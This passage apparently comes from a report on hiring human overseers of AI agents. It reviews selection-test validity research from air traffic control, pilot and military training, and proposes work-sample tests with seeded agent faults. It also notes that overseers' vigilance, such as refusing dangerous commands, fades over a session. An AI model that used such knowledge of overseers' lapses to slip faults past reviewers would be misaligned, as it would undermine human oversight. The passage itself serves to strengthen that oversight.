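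Some of those 20 values were guessed from the share of applicants hired. Admissions data show how far off such guesses can be. Across 174 American colleges, the average offer rate was 62%. That would imply a u of 1.54 for the SAT, an entrance test, if colleges looked at nothing else. The actual average u was 1.2.

### The dispute over general mental ability

General mental ability is what tests of reasoning, verbal skill and numerical skill measure in common. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) called it the most valid predictor of performance when hiring people with no experience of the job. Its validity estimate of .51 influenced the field for two decades.

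The figure comes from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the US Employment Service's studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery. For jobs of medium complexity, the observed validity was .28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. Hunter had no data on the applicants for each job, so he estimated their spread by pooling workers from many jobs, which gave a u of 1.5.

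Sackett and colleagues argue that a u of 1.5 is implausible, because the employers in these studies had not used the battery to hire anyone. They kept the reliability correction, dropped the range correction, included jobs of all complexity levels and added two European meta-analyses. Their estimate is .31, which puts ability tests below structured interviews (.42) and job knowledge tests (.40). They accept that dropping the range correction may make their estimate slightly too low, but prefer this to one that could be much too high.

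A later meta-analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), covers only studies from this century. Its 153 samples, with 40,740 people, give an observed validity of .16 and a corrected one of .22.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend the larger corrections. Staff can become more alike for many reasons besides the hiring test, because employers also dismiss people who fail probation, promote the best ones and lose their first choices to competitors. They argue that researchers should correct for a reduced spread whatever its cause, and that Hunter had standard deviations from every study. They also object that a deliberately low estimate is still biased. They recommend estimates based on a formula for indirect restriction, in which the employer selected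 on something other than the test. These estimates range from .39 for unskilled jobs to .74 for professional and managerial jobs.

| Estimate, with job performance as the criterion | Observed validity | Corrected validity | Gain from hiring the top 20%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 estimate, medium-complexity jobs | .28 | .51 | 0.71 |
| 2022 estimate, all jobs, no range correction | .21 to .29 | .31 | 0.43 |
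| Critics' preferred estimates, unskilled to professional jobs | .13 to .32 | .39 to .74 | 0.55 to 1.04 |
| Studies from this century | .16 | .22 | 0.31 |

The observed validities differ much less than the corrected ones, so the argument is largely about u. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) repeated Hunter's method on a newer set of Employment Service studies with about 38,000 people. It reduced the pooled spread by 10%, because applicants for a single job vary less than the whole workforce does, and found a u of only 1.06. For the older studies, it used *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019), which reanalysed 467 of the original technical reports. With the same 10% reduction, u was about 1.16.

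If u is 1.16, the formula raises Hunter's .36 to about .41. For medium-complexity jobs, that is probably a fairer estimate from the old data than either .36 or .51. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, also attributes part of the drop to the decision not to control for job complexity. That decision does explain part of the drop, but only a small part, because including all jobs lowers the older Employment Service figure from .36 to .32 before any range correction.

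The low figures for recent studies may reflect a real change in who applies for jobs. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, analysed 649 validities from four periods and found that validity fell steeply, with or without corrections. They also found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education. When nearly every applicant has a degree, the applicants have already been selected partly on the ability the test measures. They judge that range corrections are now minimal in about three quarters of cases.

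People who apply to oversee AI agents will often be graduates, so .51 is too optimistic. But observed validities in the Employment Service data were higher in professional jobs (.32) than in unskilled ones (.13), and overseeing an agent is complex work. A figure between .2 and .4 seems reasonable for planning if performance is measured by a supervisor's rating.

The ranking of predictors is also disputed. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the ranking compares corrected with uncorrected figures. For example, integrity tests and ability tests tie at .31, but only the integrity figure includes a range correction. The objection is a fair reason not to read much into small differences in rank. Sackett, Berry and colleagues published a rebuttal, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*,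 in August 2025. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), published that September by six of the critics, makes a general case for continuing to use ability tests in hiring and admissions.

### Ratings, hands-on tests and training grades

The choice of criterion can matter as much as the choice of correction. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) reports that tests of quantitative reasoning correlate .20 with supervisors' ratings, .42 with performance in training and .47 with scores on work simulations. These correlations are uncorrected, so disagreement about u cannot explain the differences. Supervisors' ratings correlate only .20 with the simulation scores. Sackett and colleagues agree that their conclusions apply only to ratings.

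A seeded-fault test is more like a work simulation than a rating, so ability may predict it better than .31 suggests. But the simulations in these studies were simple and partly tested knowledge of procedures, so they may have resembled the ability tests. Also, people who know they are being tested may perform at their best, while an employer depends on how overseers perform on an ordinary day. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the second problem is serious, because participants often hear that their results are for research only and may not try especially hard.

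The US armed forces have some of the best data on hands-on performance. Every enlisted applicant takes a battery of ability tests, and the mathematical and verbal parts make up the enlistment test, the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald analysed data from 10,088 service members who had also taken hands-on tests, in which observers recorded the percentage of steps in a job task that each person completed successfully. *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the enlistment test correlated .24 with hands-on performance, or .39 after both corrections.

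Time in service predicted hands-on performance about as well as the enlistment test did, at .25, or .27 after correcting for unreliability alone. The same proportional increase would raise the test's .24 to only about .26, so most of its rise to .39 must come from the range correction. This correction has a firmer basis than Hunter's because the forces selected on the test and every applicant took it. Sackett and colleagues also consider large range restriction plausible in military studies.

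An employer should choose the figure that matches its pool of candidates. If it recruits from a broad group of applicants, .39 is the better guide, and hiring the top 20% would raise expected performance by 0.55 standard deviations. A company choosing overseers from engineers who have already passed a similar test should expect a validity closer to .26, and the same hiring rate would give a gain of 0.36 standard deviations.

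The same enlistment test correlated .34 with final school grades among 43,985 Air Force trainees, and .42 in a larger set of studies, both before correction. Grades are probably easier to predict because courses and ability tests both depend on reading and reasoning. An employer can use a validity for training grades to judge who is likely to do well on the course, but needs a job criterion to judge whether those people will also catch more of an agent's faults a year later.

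### What a further test adds

A valid test may still add little to the tests an employer already uses. Its incremental validity is how much it improves their predictions. Suppose an employer has a test with a validity of .30 and is considering a second with the same validity. If the two tests are uncorrelated, the best combination of them has a validity of .42. If they correlate .70, the combination reaches only about .33, because the second test mostly measures the same thing as the first. Such overlap is common. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of .50 between ability tests and tests of job knowledge.

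A small gain in validity can still be worth having in a large organisation. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a study in which Held, Carretta and Rumsey examined adding tests of coding speed and assembling objects to the US Navy's selection scores. Each test raised the validity for final school grades by about .02. In a hypothetical calculation for trainee air traffic controllers, the researchers estimated that a gain of .02 would prevent 15 training failures per 1,000 sailors. At $100,000 per sailor, the Navy would save $1.5 million.

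The hiring-gain formula gives a result of similar size. If the top 20% are selected, average performance rises by .02 × 1.40 = 0.028 standard deviations, enough to move about 11 people in 1,000 over a pass mark near the average. But the Navy had 3,447 air traffic control students from 2014 to 2022, so it would take two to three years to train 1,000 and save the $1.5 million. A company that trains 20 overseers a year could expect the same improvement to prevent about one failure every three years.

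## General ability tests and job simulations

Training an air traffic controller takes years and many trainees fail, so the agencies that employ controllers have long tested applicants and recorded who went on to qualify. *A meta-analysis on air traffic controllers selection* (Mouratille, Amadieu and Matton, 2022) pooled 51 of the resulting studies, with 65,839 people. Cognitive tests had a corrected validity of .37, compared with .15 for all other measures, including personality, motivation and life history.

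The 51 studies used many different tests. To compare them, Mouratille and colleagues sorted them by the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of mental abilities. It puts general mental ability at the top, about a dozen broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Four of the broad abilities had validities above .30:

- quantitative knowledge, or learned mathematics;
- processing speed, the pace at which someone can do simple tasks without errors;
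- short-term working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it;
- visuo-spatial processing, the ability to picture positions and movements.

Work samples, in which the candidate does a simplified piece of the job, also exceeded .30, as did scores that combined several cognitive tests.

None of the Big Five traits that most modern personality questionnaires measure (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) had a significant relation with controllers' success. Education and composites of several non-cognitive measures did better, with correlations above .30, but applicants can learn which answers score well on questionnaires about their lives. In 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs most American controllers, made a 62-question biographical test its first screening test. Fewer than 10% of the 28,000 people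 who took it in 2015 passed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Asked Whether the Air Traffic Controller Test Works* (2026) recounts that an FAA official later swore that applicants had pooled their answers to work out the scoring. Applicants can practise for ability tests too, but they still have to perform the task during the test.

### Why validity falls after the classroom

Air traffic controllers train in two stages, first with lessons, exams and simulators, and then by handling live traffic under supervision. Cognitive tests had a validity of .50 for the first stage and .18 for the second. By the formula in the previous section, hiring the top 20% of scorers would raise performance by 0.70 standard deviations in the first stage and 0.25 in the second. An employer of overseers cares mostly about the second figure.

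Part of the drop could come from range restriction, because trainees who fail the first stage never reach the second. Suppose 30% fail, close to the rate that AVweb's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Air Traffic Controller Training* gives for the FAA's academy in 2024. Suppose also that classroom results correlate .50 with both the test and later job performance. A correlation of .18 among trainees who pass then corresponds to about .28 among everyone who started. On these assumptions, range restriction explains about a third of the drop.

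The rest may come from what each stage measures. Written exams resemble ability tests, as the military school grades in the previous section did, but handling live traffic requires something else as well. A study of US Air Force trainees offers a partial check on this explanation. It compared different kinds of tests and outcomes within a single course of about eight weeks, so neither missing trainees nor the passage of years could explain the differences it found.

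Carretta and King (2008), in *USAF Enlisted Air Traffic Controller Selection*, gave the trainees parts of AT-SAT, the battery of eight subtests that the FAA had adopted in 2002. The right-hand column shows, without any corrections, how well each subtest predicted whether a trainee graduated or failed.

| AT-SAT subtest | What the candidate does | Correlation with graduating |
|---|---|---|
| Dials | Reads a cluster of instruments | −.03 |
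| Applied Math | Solves problems about distance, speed and time | −.06 |
| Scan | Spots targets on a changing display | .06 |
| Angles | Judges the angle between two lines | .01 |
| Letter Factory | Sorts letters on four moving assembly lines under complex rules | .02 |
| Air Traffic Scenarios | Directs aircraft in a simple radar simulation | .36 |
| Analogies | Completes verbal and visual analogies | .00 |
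| Experience Questionnaire | Answers questions about past experiences and habits | .17 |

Air Traffic Scenarios, the work sample, takes 95 minutes. The candidate has to learn a set of rules, remember them and decide which aircraft to deal with first. The score combines efficiency, safety and accuracy.

The 290 trainees in this part of the analysis had also taken the armed forces' ability battery, and the Air Force had used its verbal and arithmetic parts to select them. The score on those parts correlated .16 with graduation, compared with .36 for the simulation, and the two scores together predicted graduation no better than the simulation alone. But the ability score correlated more strongly with average grades on written tests (.41) than the simulation did (.31). A pass/fail outcome such as graduation shrinks both correlations by the same proportion, so it can't explain this reversal.

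This fits the idea that general ability predicts exam results while a simulation predicts whether someone can do the work. The fit is imperfect because graduating also depended on exams. Of the 84 trainees who failed, 50 failed for academic reasons and 34 for poor performance.

The comparison also somewhat understates the predictive validity of the ability score, because the Air Force had already used it to select the trainees. Correcting for range restriction raises the validity of the ability score to .42 and that of the simulation to .51, and the two together reach .52. General ability evidently mattered, but the Air Force had already gained most of the benefit of selecting for it before the course began.

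The simulation would have helped identify the trainees most likely to fail. When Carretta and King ranked the 290 trainees by ability score alone, 13 of the bottom 49 had failed. Combining ability and simulation scores raised that number to 23. They chose the weights for the combination to fit these same trainees, so it would probably do slightly worse with a new class.

Letter Factory correlated only .02 with graduation. This is surprising because, like the traffic simulation, it is a long, busy task with complex rules that requires memory and setting priorities. The gap between the two subtests' correlations is much too large to be chance. Letter Factory did predict written grades slightly, but for the practical side of controlling, it was no substitute for a task that looked like the job.

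### Live traffic in Germany

The Air Force course ended before its graduates handled much traffic on their own, but the German Aerospace Center (DLR) followed trainees further. DLR selects trainee controllers for DFS, the company that runs Germany's air traffic control. *Validating ATCO Selection and Training* (Seemüller, Hasse and colleagues, 2024) tracked 603 people who passed selection and began training between 2010 and 2018.

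Applicants first took 11 cognitive tests of memory, attention, processing speed and spatial ability. Those who passed took two work samples. In the first, they guided aircraft through a simulated airspace while responding to tasks they heard over headphones or speakers. An examiner watched, gave feedback and rated them. In the second, they kept a digital board of flight information in order while doing four kinds of task at once. Team exercises, an oral English exam and an interview followed. Only 6% of applicants passed the whole selection process.

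The work samples predicted performance in initial training, performance on live traffic, and whether trainees passed the training as a whole. The cognitive tests were systematically related only to performance in initial training, and the links were most consistent for memory and processing speed.

Seemüller and colleagues warn that such strict selection could hide a real effect of the cognitive tests. But the same 603 people had also passed the work samples, which still predicted success on live traffic. Strict selection therefore probably explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of test.

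Of every 100 people who started, about 92 passed initial training, but only 70 fully qualified as controllers in the kind of post they had trained for. Nearly three quarters of the failures came after initial training, in the stage that the cognitive tests didn't predict.

The interview also predicted all three outcomes. It was conducted by two controllers and two psychologists, who had the applicant's earlier results. They also set difficult problems and coached the applicant through them, to see how quickly the person could use advice. Because the board already knew the work-sample scores, we can't tell from these results how much the interview would add to them. The team exercises showed no systematic link to training results, but DLR used them mainly to reject people who worked very badly with others, and those people never entered the sample.

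Trainees with better final school grades, and those who had never repeated a year, also did better in training. Taking advanced courses in mathematics, physics or English made no difference. DLR gives applicants a personality questionnaire but uses it only to suggest questions for the interview. This seems sensible given the results for the Big Five.

### AT-SAT with real applicants

The FAA's experience with AT-SAT shows how far a validity figure can fall between development and use. The agency first tried the battery on about 1,000 of its existing controllers, all of whom handled traffic between airports. *Documentation of Validity for the AT-SAT Computerized Test Battery, Volume II* (Ramos, Heil and Manning, 2001) explains that the developers wanted to measure both how controllers usually work and what they can do at their best. Supervisors and peers rated the controllers' usual work,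 and the developers wrote a computer-based test of judging traffic situations to measure their best.

AT-SAT scores correlated .52 with the combined result, before any corrections. In a later study of 302 tower controllers, the correlation was .42. Both are very high for a selection test, and the study designs probably raised them. Part of the combined result came from a computer test about air traffic. Experience may also have raised both the AT-SAT scores and the combined result, since the controllers already directed aircraft for a living and the AT-SAT includes a simulation of that work. In the tower study, the researchers also chose the subtest weights that best fitted the same 302 people.

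Neither study followed applicants from the test to the job, and by 2010 people were questioning whether AT-SAT worked. The developers had predicted that about 67% of applicants would pass once the subtest weights were changed, but more than 90% did. A congressional committee chairman questioned whether the test could identify potential controllers. An independent panel then looked for studies of people who had taken AT-SAT as applicants and later entered training, but found none.

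In *The Validity of the Air Traffic Selection and Training (AT-SAT) Test Battery*, Broach, Byrne and colleagues (2013) checked whether 1,950 controllers hired from 2007 to 2009 had become fully certified at their first facility. Certification correlated .127 with AT-SAT scores. Because the FAA had used the test to select these controllers, their scores varied less than those of applicants. Correcting for this range restriction, with a u of about 1.5 from the actual applicants, raises the correlation to .188.

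Broach and colleagues offer several reasons for the low figure. On average, 34 months passed between the test and the end of training. Some people may have left because of housing costs, commuting or childcare, which no aptitude test could predict. The original weights were meant to identify people who would perform above average as controllers, rather than people who would simply become certified.

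Recording performance only as pass or fail also lowers the correlation. About 80% of the sample certified. If performance follows a bell curve, a correlation with an 80:20 split is only about 70% as large as it would be with a full scale of performance, so the correlation of .188 would rise to .27 (.188 / .70). In addition, 212 of the 390 people counted as unsuccessful had moved to another air traffic facility, usually a less complex one, and may have done well there.

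AT-SAT was a weak but somewhat useful predictor of certification. Among new hires who scored 85 or more, 82% certified at their first facility, compared with 71% of those who scored between 70 and 85. Broach and colleagues estimate that hiring only from the top band would have avoided 77 failures and saved about $7 million. That would be true only if the FAA had left the lower band's 261 jobs empty. If it had filled them with people from the top band, about 48 of the replacements would have failed. There would then have been about 29 fewer failures overall, saving $2.7 million at the same cost per trainee.

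### The test the FAA uses now

In November 2016 the FAA introduced a successor, the Air Traffic Skills Assessment (ATSA), which applicants without controller experience still have to take. According to a 2023 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had taken reasonable steps to identify the skills the job requires and build a test around them, but had no plan for finding out whether the test selects people who succeed. Of the roughly 1,000 people who had taken the ATSA and graduated from the academy since the 2018 fiscal year, only 126 had certified by the time of the audit.

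The agency agreed to evaluate the test and promised to finish by October 2023. More than two years later, it still couldn't compare test scores with certification, because the three data systems that held the records didn't share an identifier for each person. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, merged the records itself for *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025). Bureaucracy Times reports that 29% of candidates who scored 85 or more had certified or were still in training, compared with 9% of those who scored from 80 to 84.9.

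That is a large gap, but it doesn't establish that the test works. The FAA prefers high scorers when it makes offers, so some of the gap may only reflect who got a job. GAO called the analysis illustrative and noted that the score thresholds had changed over the period. A better comparison would use only people who had started training.

The FAA has been developing a new version of the ATSA, which officials planned to have ready in 2026. On 16 October 2026 the inspector general announced another audit of the current version. The easiest lesson for a new overseer selection programme to apply from this history is to give each candidate one identifying number and use it in both hiring and performance records.

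### Pilots and drone pilots

Studies of pilot selection have found broadly similar results. Martinussen's *Psychological Measures as Predictors of Pilot Performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of 66 samples, found an average validity of .24 for cognitive tests, .30 for previous training experience and .37 for indexes that combine several tests. The indexes' advantage is about what combining tests should produce, since five tests with validities of .24 and correlations of .25 with one another would have a combined validity of .38. A pilot also has to do several things well, so an index that covers more of them should predict better than a long test of any one.

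Drone pilots are closer to overseers of AI agents, because software does much of the flying. *Predictive Validity of Pilot Selection Instruments for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Training Outcome* (Carretta, 2013) found that the scores the US Air Force uses to choose conventional pilots also predicted who completed drone training. This suggests that a good set of tests may remain useful when work becomes more automated. But completing the training shows that someone learned to operate the aircraft, not whether they would notice the autopilot making a mistake in the sixth hour of a quiet mission.

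### What carries over to overseeing agents

Researchers studying controllers and pilots mostly measured whether people learned to direct traffic or fly an aircraft themselves. Overseers of AI agents have to catch faults in work that they didn't do and that usually looks fine. None of the correlations in this section estimates how well a test predicts how well people will do this.

The safest use of a general ability test is therefore to predict who will do well in a training course for overseers, especially one with written exams. For predicting performance after the course, the controller studies suggest assuming a figure in the lower half of the .2 to .4 range given earlier.

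The case for a work sample is stronger, though it rests on an analogy with air traffic control. In both the Air Force and the German studies, performance on simulated traffic predicted success in practical training better than cognitive tests did. Letter Factory's failure suggests that the simulation has to resemble the actual work. If so, an employer selecting overseers would do better to test candidates on recorded runs of an AI agent with seeded faults than on a generic multitasking game.

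Air Traffic Scenarios also suggests how to test people with no experience, since candidates learn the rules as part of the test. An employer could invent a small company with a dozen rules about refunds and account access, and give candidates 15 minutes to learn them. The candidates would then review an agent's work for the company, some of which breaks a rule. This would measure how well a person applies a standard to an agent's actions. An employer who also needs the kind of knowledge that let Ryo, the fruit-fly researcher, see at a glance that a plot of leg movements was wrong has to test for it separately.

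A reliable work sample for auditors would take a long time. In the Microsoft study of recorded agent runs described earlier, people took about four minutes to recognise a wrong answer, so a test as long as Air Traffic Scenarios (95 minutes) would have room for about 24 answers. If half of them were faulty, the hit rate would have a reliability of only about .54 on the earlier assumptions. A work sample that would have a validity of .50 with perfect measurement would then have a validity of about .37. Reaching a reliability of .70 would take 24 faulty answers and more than three hours. Single commands take seconds to judge, so a 95-minute test for people who approve an agent's actions one at a time could include hundreds of items. For auditors, it might be better to give the long test only to candidates who have passed a shorter one, as DLR does.

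The coaching part of the German method may transfer less well. The radar simulation and the interview both tested how well applicants responded to a coach, and trainees then handled live traffic with a coach beside them. Some of the tests' validity may have come from this similarity to the training. Most people who use AI agents get little feedback on the faults they miss, so the ability to learn from a coach can't help them much unless their employer provides one.

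Employers of overseers also have an advantage over the FAA, which waited nearly three years on average to learn whether a new controller had succeeded. A company can plant faults in the work an overseer reviews during the first month and immediately compare the results with the hiring test. The radar simulation predicted success in a job that changed slowly, but a new AI model can make different mistakes from the one it replaces. The company will therefore need to repeat the comparison often, since a work sample built on last year's faults may select people who are good at finding errors that agents no longer make.

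## Multitasking, working memory and attention control

People who use AI agents often run several at once and switch between them as each one finishes or needs help. An employer might therefore want to test how well candidates handle several tasks at once. But a test that requires multitasking doesn't necessarily predict success. Letter Factory, the multitasking game in the FAA's old test battery for air traffic controllers, barely predicted which Air Force trainees graduated. A multitasking test is worth adding only if it measures something that matters in the job and that ability tests miss.

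### How multitasking tests work

SynWin, a test from 1994, divides a computer screen into four parts. In one, the person memorises six letters and says every ten seconds whether a new letter was among them. In another, they add three-digit numbers. In the other two, they reset a gauge before it runs empty and click when they hear a high tone but not a low one. The four tasks run together in five-minute blocks and produce a single score. A correct sum adds 20 points and each second with an empty gauge subtracts 10, so two people can reach the same total by neglecting different tasks.

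Control Tower, a newer test, more closely resembles an overseer's work. The person spends ten minutes on one main task, matching numbers, letters and symbols by fixed rules, while radar blips, coloured signals and landing requests interrupt. The main task and the interruptions have separate scores.

### How attention-control tests work

Attention control is the ability to keep attention on what matters for the task and to resist distraction. The antisaccade task tests this by having a person look at a cross in the middle of a screen. An asterisk flashes on one side for a tenth of a second, then a Q or an O appears on the other side for another tenth of a second before a pattern covers it. Anyone who glances at the asterisk will probably miss the letter. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) argue that this glance is hard to resist because people evolved to look automatically at moving things, which could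 be predators or prey. The score is the share of 72 letters the person identifies, and guessing would get half right.

The sustained-attention-to-cue task adds a wait between the cue and the target. A circle appears somewhere on the screen and shrinks to mark the place to watch. After 2 to 12 seconds, an asterisk blinks in the middle of the screen as a distraction, and then a block of nine letters appears inside the circle. The person has an eighth of a second to read the central letter, which is a B, D, P or R. The test takes about 15 minutes, so it measures lapses of attention over seconds, unlike watch-keeping tasks.

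A third test, selective visual arrays, flashes red and blue rectangles for a quarter of a second. The person has to remember the angles of the rectangles in only one colour and then say whether a marked rectangle has turned. It isn't a traditional attention test, and it also requires memory.

### Is multitasking more than general ability?

In *Improving the Validity of the Armed Service Vocational Aptitude Battery*, Martin, Mashburn and Engle (2020) gave 171 young adults in Atlanta three multitasking tests, including SynWin and Control Tower. The participants also took attention-control tests and solved puzzles that measure fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). They answered practice-book questions for the US military's ability battery because the real questions are restricted.

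The battery explained 77% of the variation in multitasking. That figure comes from a statistical model that relates what the battery's subtests share to what the multitasking tests share, which removes most of the noise in each test. When the researchers added attention control and fluid intelligence to the model, each uniquely explained about a fifth of the variation, and the battery no longer made a significant unique contribution. The battery apparently predicted multitasking mostly because people with good attention control and reasoning do well on both.

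Based on people's actual scores, which include measurement noise, the battery explained 47% of the variation in multitasking (a correlation of .68). Adding the fluid-intelligence puzzles raised this to 56% (.75), and adding the attention tests raised it to 62% (.79), so most of the predictive power came from the battery.

*Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability* (Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, used three new attention tests that take under three minutes each. In Stroop Squared, for example, the word RED might appear in blue letters. The right answer is the option that reads BLUE, whatever colour it is printed in. The person has to ignore the word's meaning in the question and its colour in the answers. After 30 seconds of practice, they answer as many items as they can in 90 seconds. Flanker Squared and Simon Squared create similar conflicts with arrows.

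Among 474 people tested online, the three short tests predicted multitasking well, and two tests of general ability added nothing to the prediction. But the online participants could have looked up answers to the ability tests. When 321 people took the tests under supervision in a laboratory, the military's enlistment test, attention control and processing speed each contributed independently to the prediction, and processing speed had the largest effect.

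Working memory correlated .52 with multitasking in the statistical model, but it made almost no contribution of its own once the model included attention control and speed. The researchers measured working memory with tasks such as remembering a series of arrows while judging whether rotated letters were mirror images. An employer that already tests attention control and speed would probably gain little from a separate working-memory test.

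In the laboratory data, multitasking correlated .91 with attention control and .89 with processing speed after noise was removed. Its correlation with the enlistment test was only .62, so it involved more than that test measures, but it was close to a mixture of abilities that psychologists can test separately. Similarities between the tests may have inflated these correlations. SynWin and the ability battery both include arithmetic, and the attention and multitasking tests both reward quick, accurate clicking.

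### The dispute over what attention tests measure

The strong link with speed is relevant to an older dispute about whether attention control is a single ability. Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues question whether it is in *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control?* Researchers traditionally measured attention control by subtracting a person's performance on easy items, such as the word RED in red letters, from their performance on conflicting ones, such as RED in blue letters. The difference is meant to reflect only the effect of resisting distraction. But people who do well on one of these measures often do no better than others on another.

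One explanation is that subtraction leaves mostly noise. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) tested this in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* by reanalysing several datasets with a model that allows for noise and for people who favour speed over accuracy. They still found no consistent ability that the tasks shared.

Engle's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which developed the three-minute tests, avoids subtraction and scores performance on the whole task. These scores correlate with each other much more strongly than subtraction scores do. Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues object that the scores may correlate because general speed also improves performance on every such task. They cite a study by Löffler and colleagues in which speed on simple choices completely explained what the attention tasks had in common.

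*A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) defends the idea of attention control, because both the three-minute tests and older ones gave reliable scores that correlated with each other. But it also found that the three-minute tests overlapped with processing speed more than earlier work had suggested. A score can be useful to an employer even if it's unclear what the test measures. Before buying an attention test, though, the employer should check whether a one-minute test of comparing strings of digits predicts performance just as well.

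### Attention tests and Navy trainees

All of these studies predicted scores on one computer test from scores on others. Burgoyne and colleagues instead followed people through military training. They tested 119 trainee air traffic controllers, 293 student pilots and 78 student flight officers, whose training emphasises navigation. All had already passed the Navy's usual selection tests.

The controllers' course lasts about 14 weeks, and a trainee who fails a unit has to repeat it. Only 36% finished without repeating anything, and 24% failed for academic reasons. Attention control uniquely explained 9.1% of the variation in the number of these setbacks (variation the enlistment test could not explain), and the enlistment test uniquely explained 5.2%. Among flight officers, attention control uniquely explained 11.8% of the variation in grades in a six-week classroom course before flight training,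 compared with 6.6% for the Navy's academic rating. Attention control added nothing significant for aviators.

The figures for controllers and flight officers are too high because they combine results from different numbers of people. Among the 56 controllers who had taken the enlistment test and all three attention tests, the two kinds of test together explained 15.6% of the variation. The published 9.1% comes from subtracting the 6.5% that the enlistment test explained among 115 trainees. But the enlistment test explained 8.4% among the 56, so the gain among the same people is 7.3 percentage points. The flight officers' 11.8% has the same problem, and the corresponding figure is 7.7.

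In groups this small, even three tests with no predictive value would appear to have some, because the model fits their scores to chance differences between trainees. The right-hand column of the table shows the average gain they would produce.

| Group and outcome | People with all scores | Explained by the existing test | Explained after adding attention tests | Gain, in percentage points | Average gain from three useless tests |
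|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, academic setbacks | 56 | 8.4% | 15.6% | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Flight officers, classroom grades before flight training | 52 | 13.0% | 20.7% | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Flight officers, flight grades | 51 | 1.1% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 6.1 |

None of these gains is statistically significant. After a standard adjustment for overfitting, the attention tests raise predictive validity by about .04 for controllers' setbacks and for flight officers' classroom grades, but do not raise it for flight grades.

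Attention tests significantly improved predictions of which controllers would fail the course. The share of correct predictions rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but that is a difference of three people among 56 trainees. Nearly all of the controllers' result came from the coloured-rectangles task. The antisaccade and cue tasks did not significantly predict any of the controllers' outcomes, although the cue task predicted the flight officers' classroom grades.

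The aviators' results are the best evidence against a large benefit. The aviators were by far the biggest group, and the researchers calculated a 99% chance of detecting a correlation of .24 in a group of that size. The strongest correlation between an attention test and any of the aviators' outcomes was .13. Burgoyne and colleagues also did not preregister their analyses. With three groups, three outcomes for each and several tests, a few promising correlations could easily arise by chance.

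Earlier selection also affects the comparison, because the controllers' enlistment scores varied only about 40% as much as those of young Americans in general. Correcting for this raises the enlistment test's correlation with avoiding setbacks from .26 to .56, and the rectangle test's from .30 to .47. The correction is probably too large, because people who apply to be controllers vary less than the whole population. But it makes the enlistment test the better predictor of the two, so an employer choosing from a broad group of applicants should test general ability first.

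Coyne, Draheim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of New Measures of Spatial Ability and Attention Control*, gave the three-minute tests to 114 naval flight students. The students' combined attention score correlated .39 with their grades in an introductory course, compared with .50 for the Navy's academic rating. Adding the attention score and a new map-reading test to the rating raised the variation in grades explained from 24% to 28%, after adjusting for chance, which is again a gain in validity of about .04. Only the attention score contributed significantly. The new tests did not improve predictions of who would have to repeat part of the course, and none of the tests predicted who would drop out.

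A gain of .04 would be small, but the three tests take less than nine minutes. If an employer hired the top 20% of applicants and the gain carried over to oversight, new overseers would perform about 0.06 standard deviations better. In the earlier example, where overseers catch half of all faults on average, each would catch about eight more of every 1,000 faults. But the gain comes from classroom results, and Engle's laboratory was involved in both Navy studies, so an independent study that measured job performance would be more convincing.

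Some evidence comes from outside the classroom. Mashburn and colleagues describe a study by Bosco, Allen and Singh of workers in private financial firms. Adding attention tests to the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general ability, improved predictions of supervisors' ratings and of performance on a simulated management task. Mashburn and colleagues also cite work by Nye and colleagues on a Navy test in which applicants track one aircraft with a joystick and another with a throttle while listening for numbers in one ear. The test improved predictions of how well student pilots flew. However, flying also requires hand-eye coordination, which is of little use for reviewing an agent's code.

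Some attention tests may also help employers avoid excluding one racial group disproportionately. In Burgoyne and colleagues' study, white trainees scored about half a standard deviation higher than nonwhite trainees on the enlistment test. The differences on the antisaccade and rectangle tests were under 0.2 standard deviations and could have been chance. But the cue task had the largest gap, at 0.75 standard deviations, so employers have to check each test separately.

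### Running several agents in parallel

How many agents one person can supervise depends first on how long each agent works alone and how long its output takes to review. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and the review takes four, roughly the time people needed to recognise a wrong answer in the Microsoft study. One person could then keep six agents busy (24 ÷ 4). If the person also needs a minute to recall what each agent was doing, the number falls to five (25 ÷ 5), and if reviews take eight minutes, it falls to about three. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out and use it to estimate how many robots one operator can handle.

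These are upper limits, because they leave no time for breaks or for an agent that goes badly wrong and needs half an hour of attention. They also assume that the person reviews the sixth agent's work as carefully as the first's. There is reason to doubt this, because refusals became rarer as a session went on in Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands.

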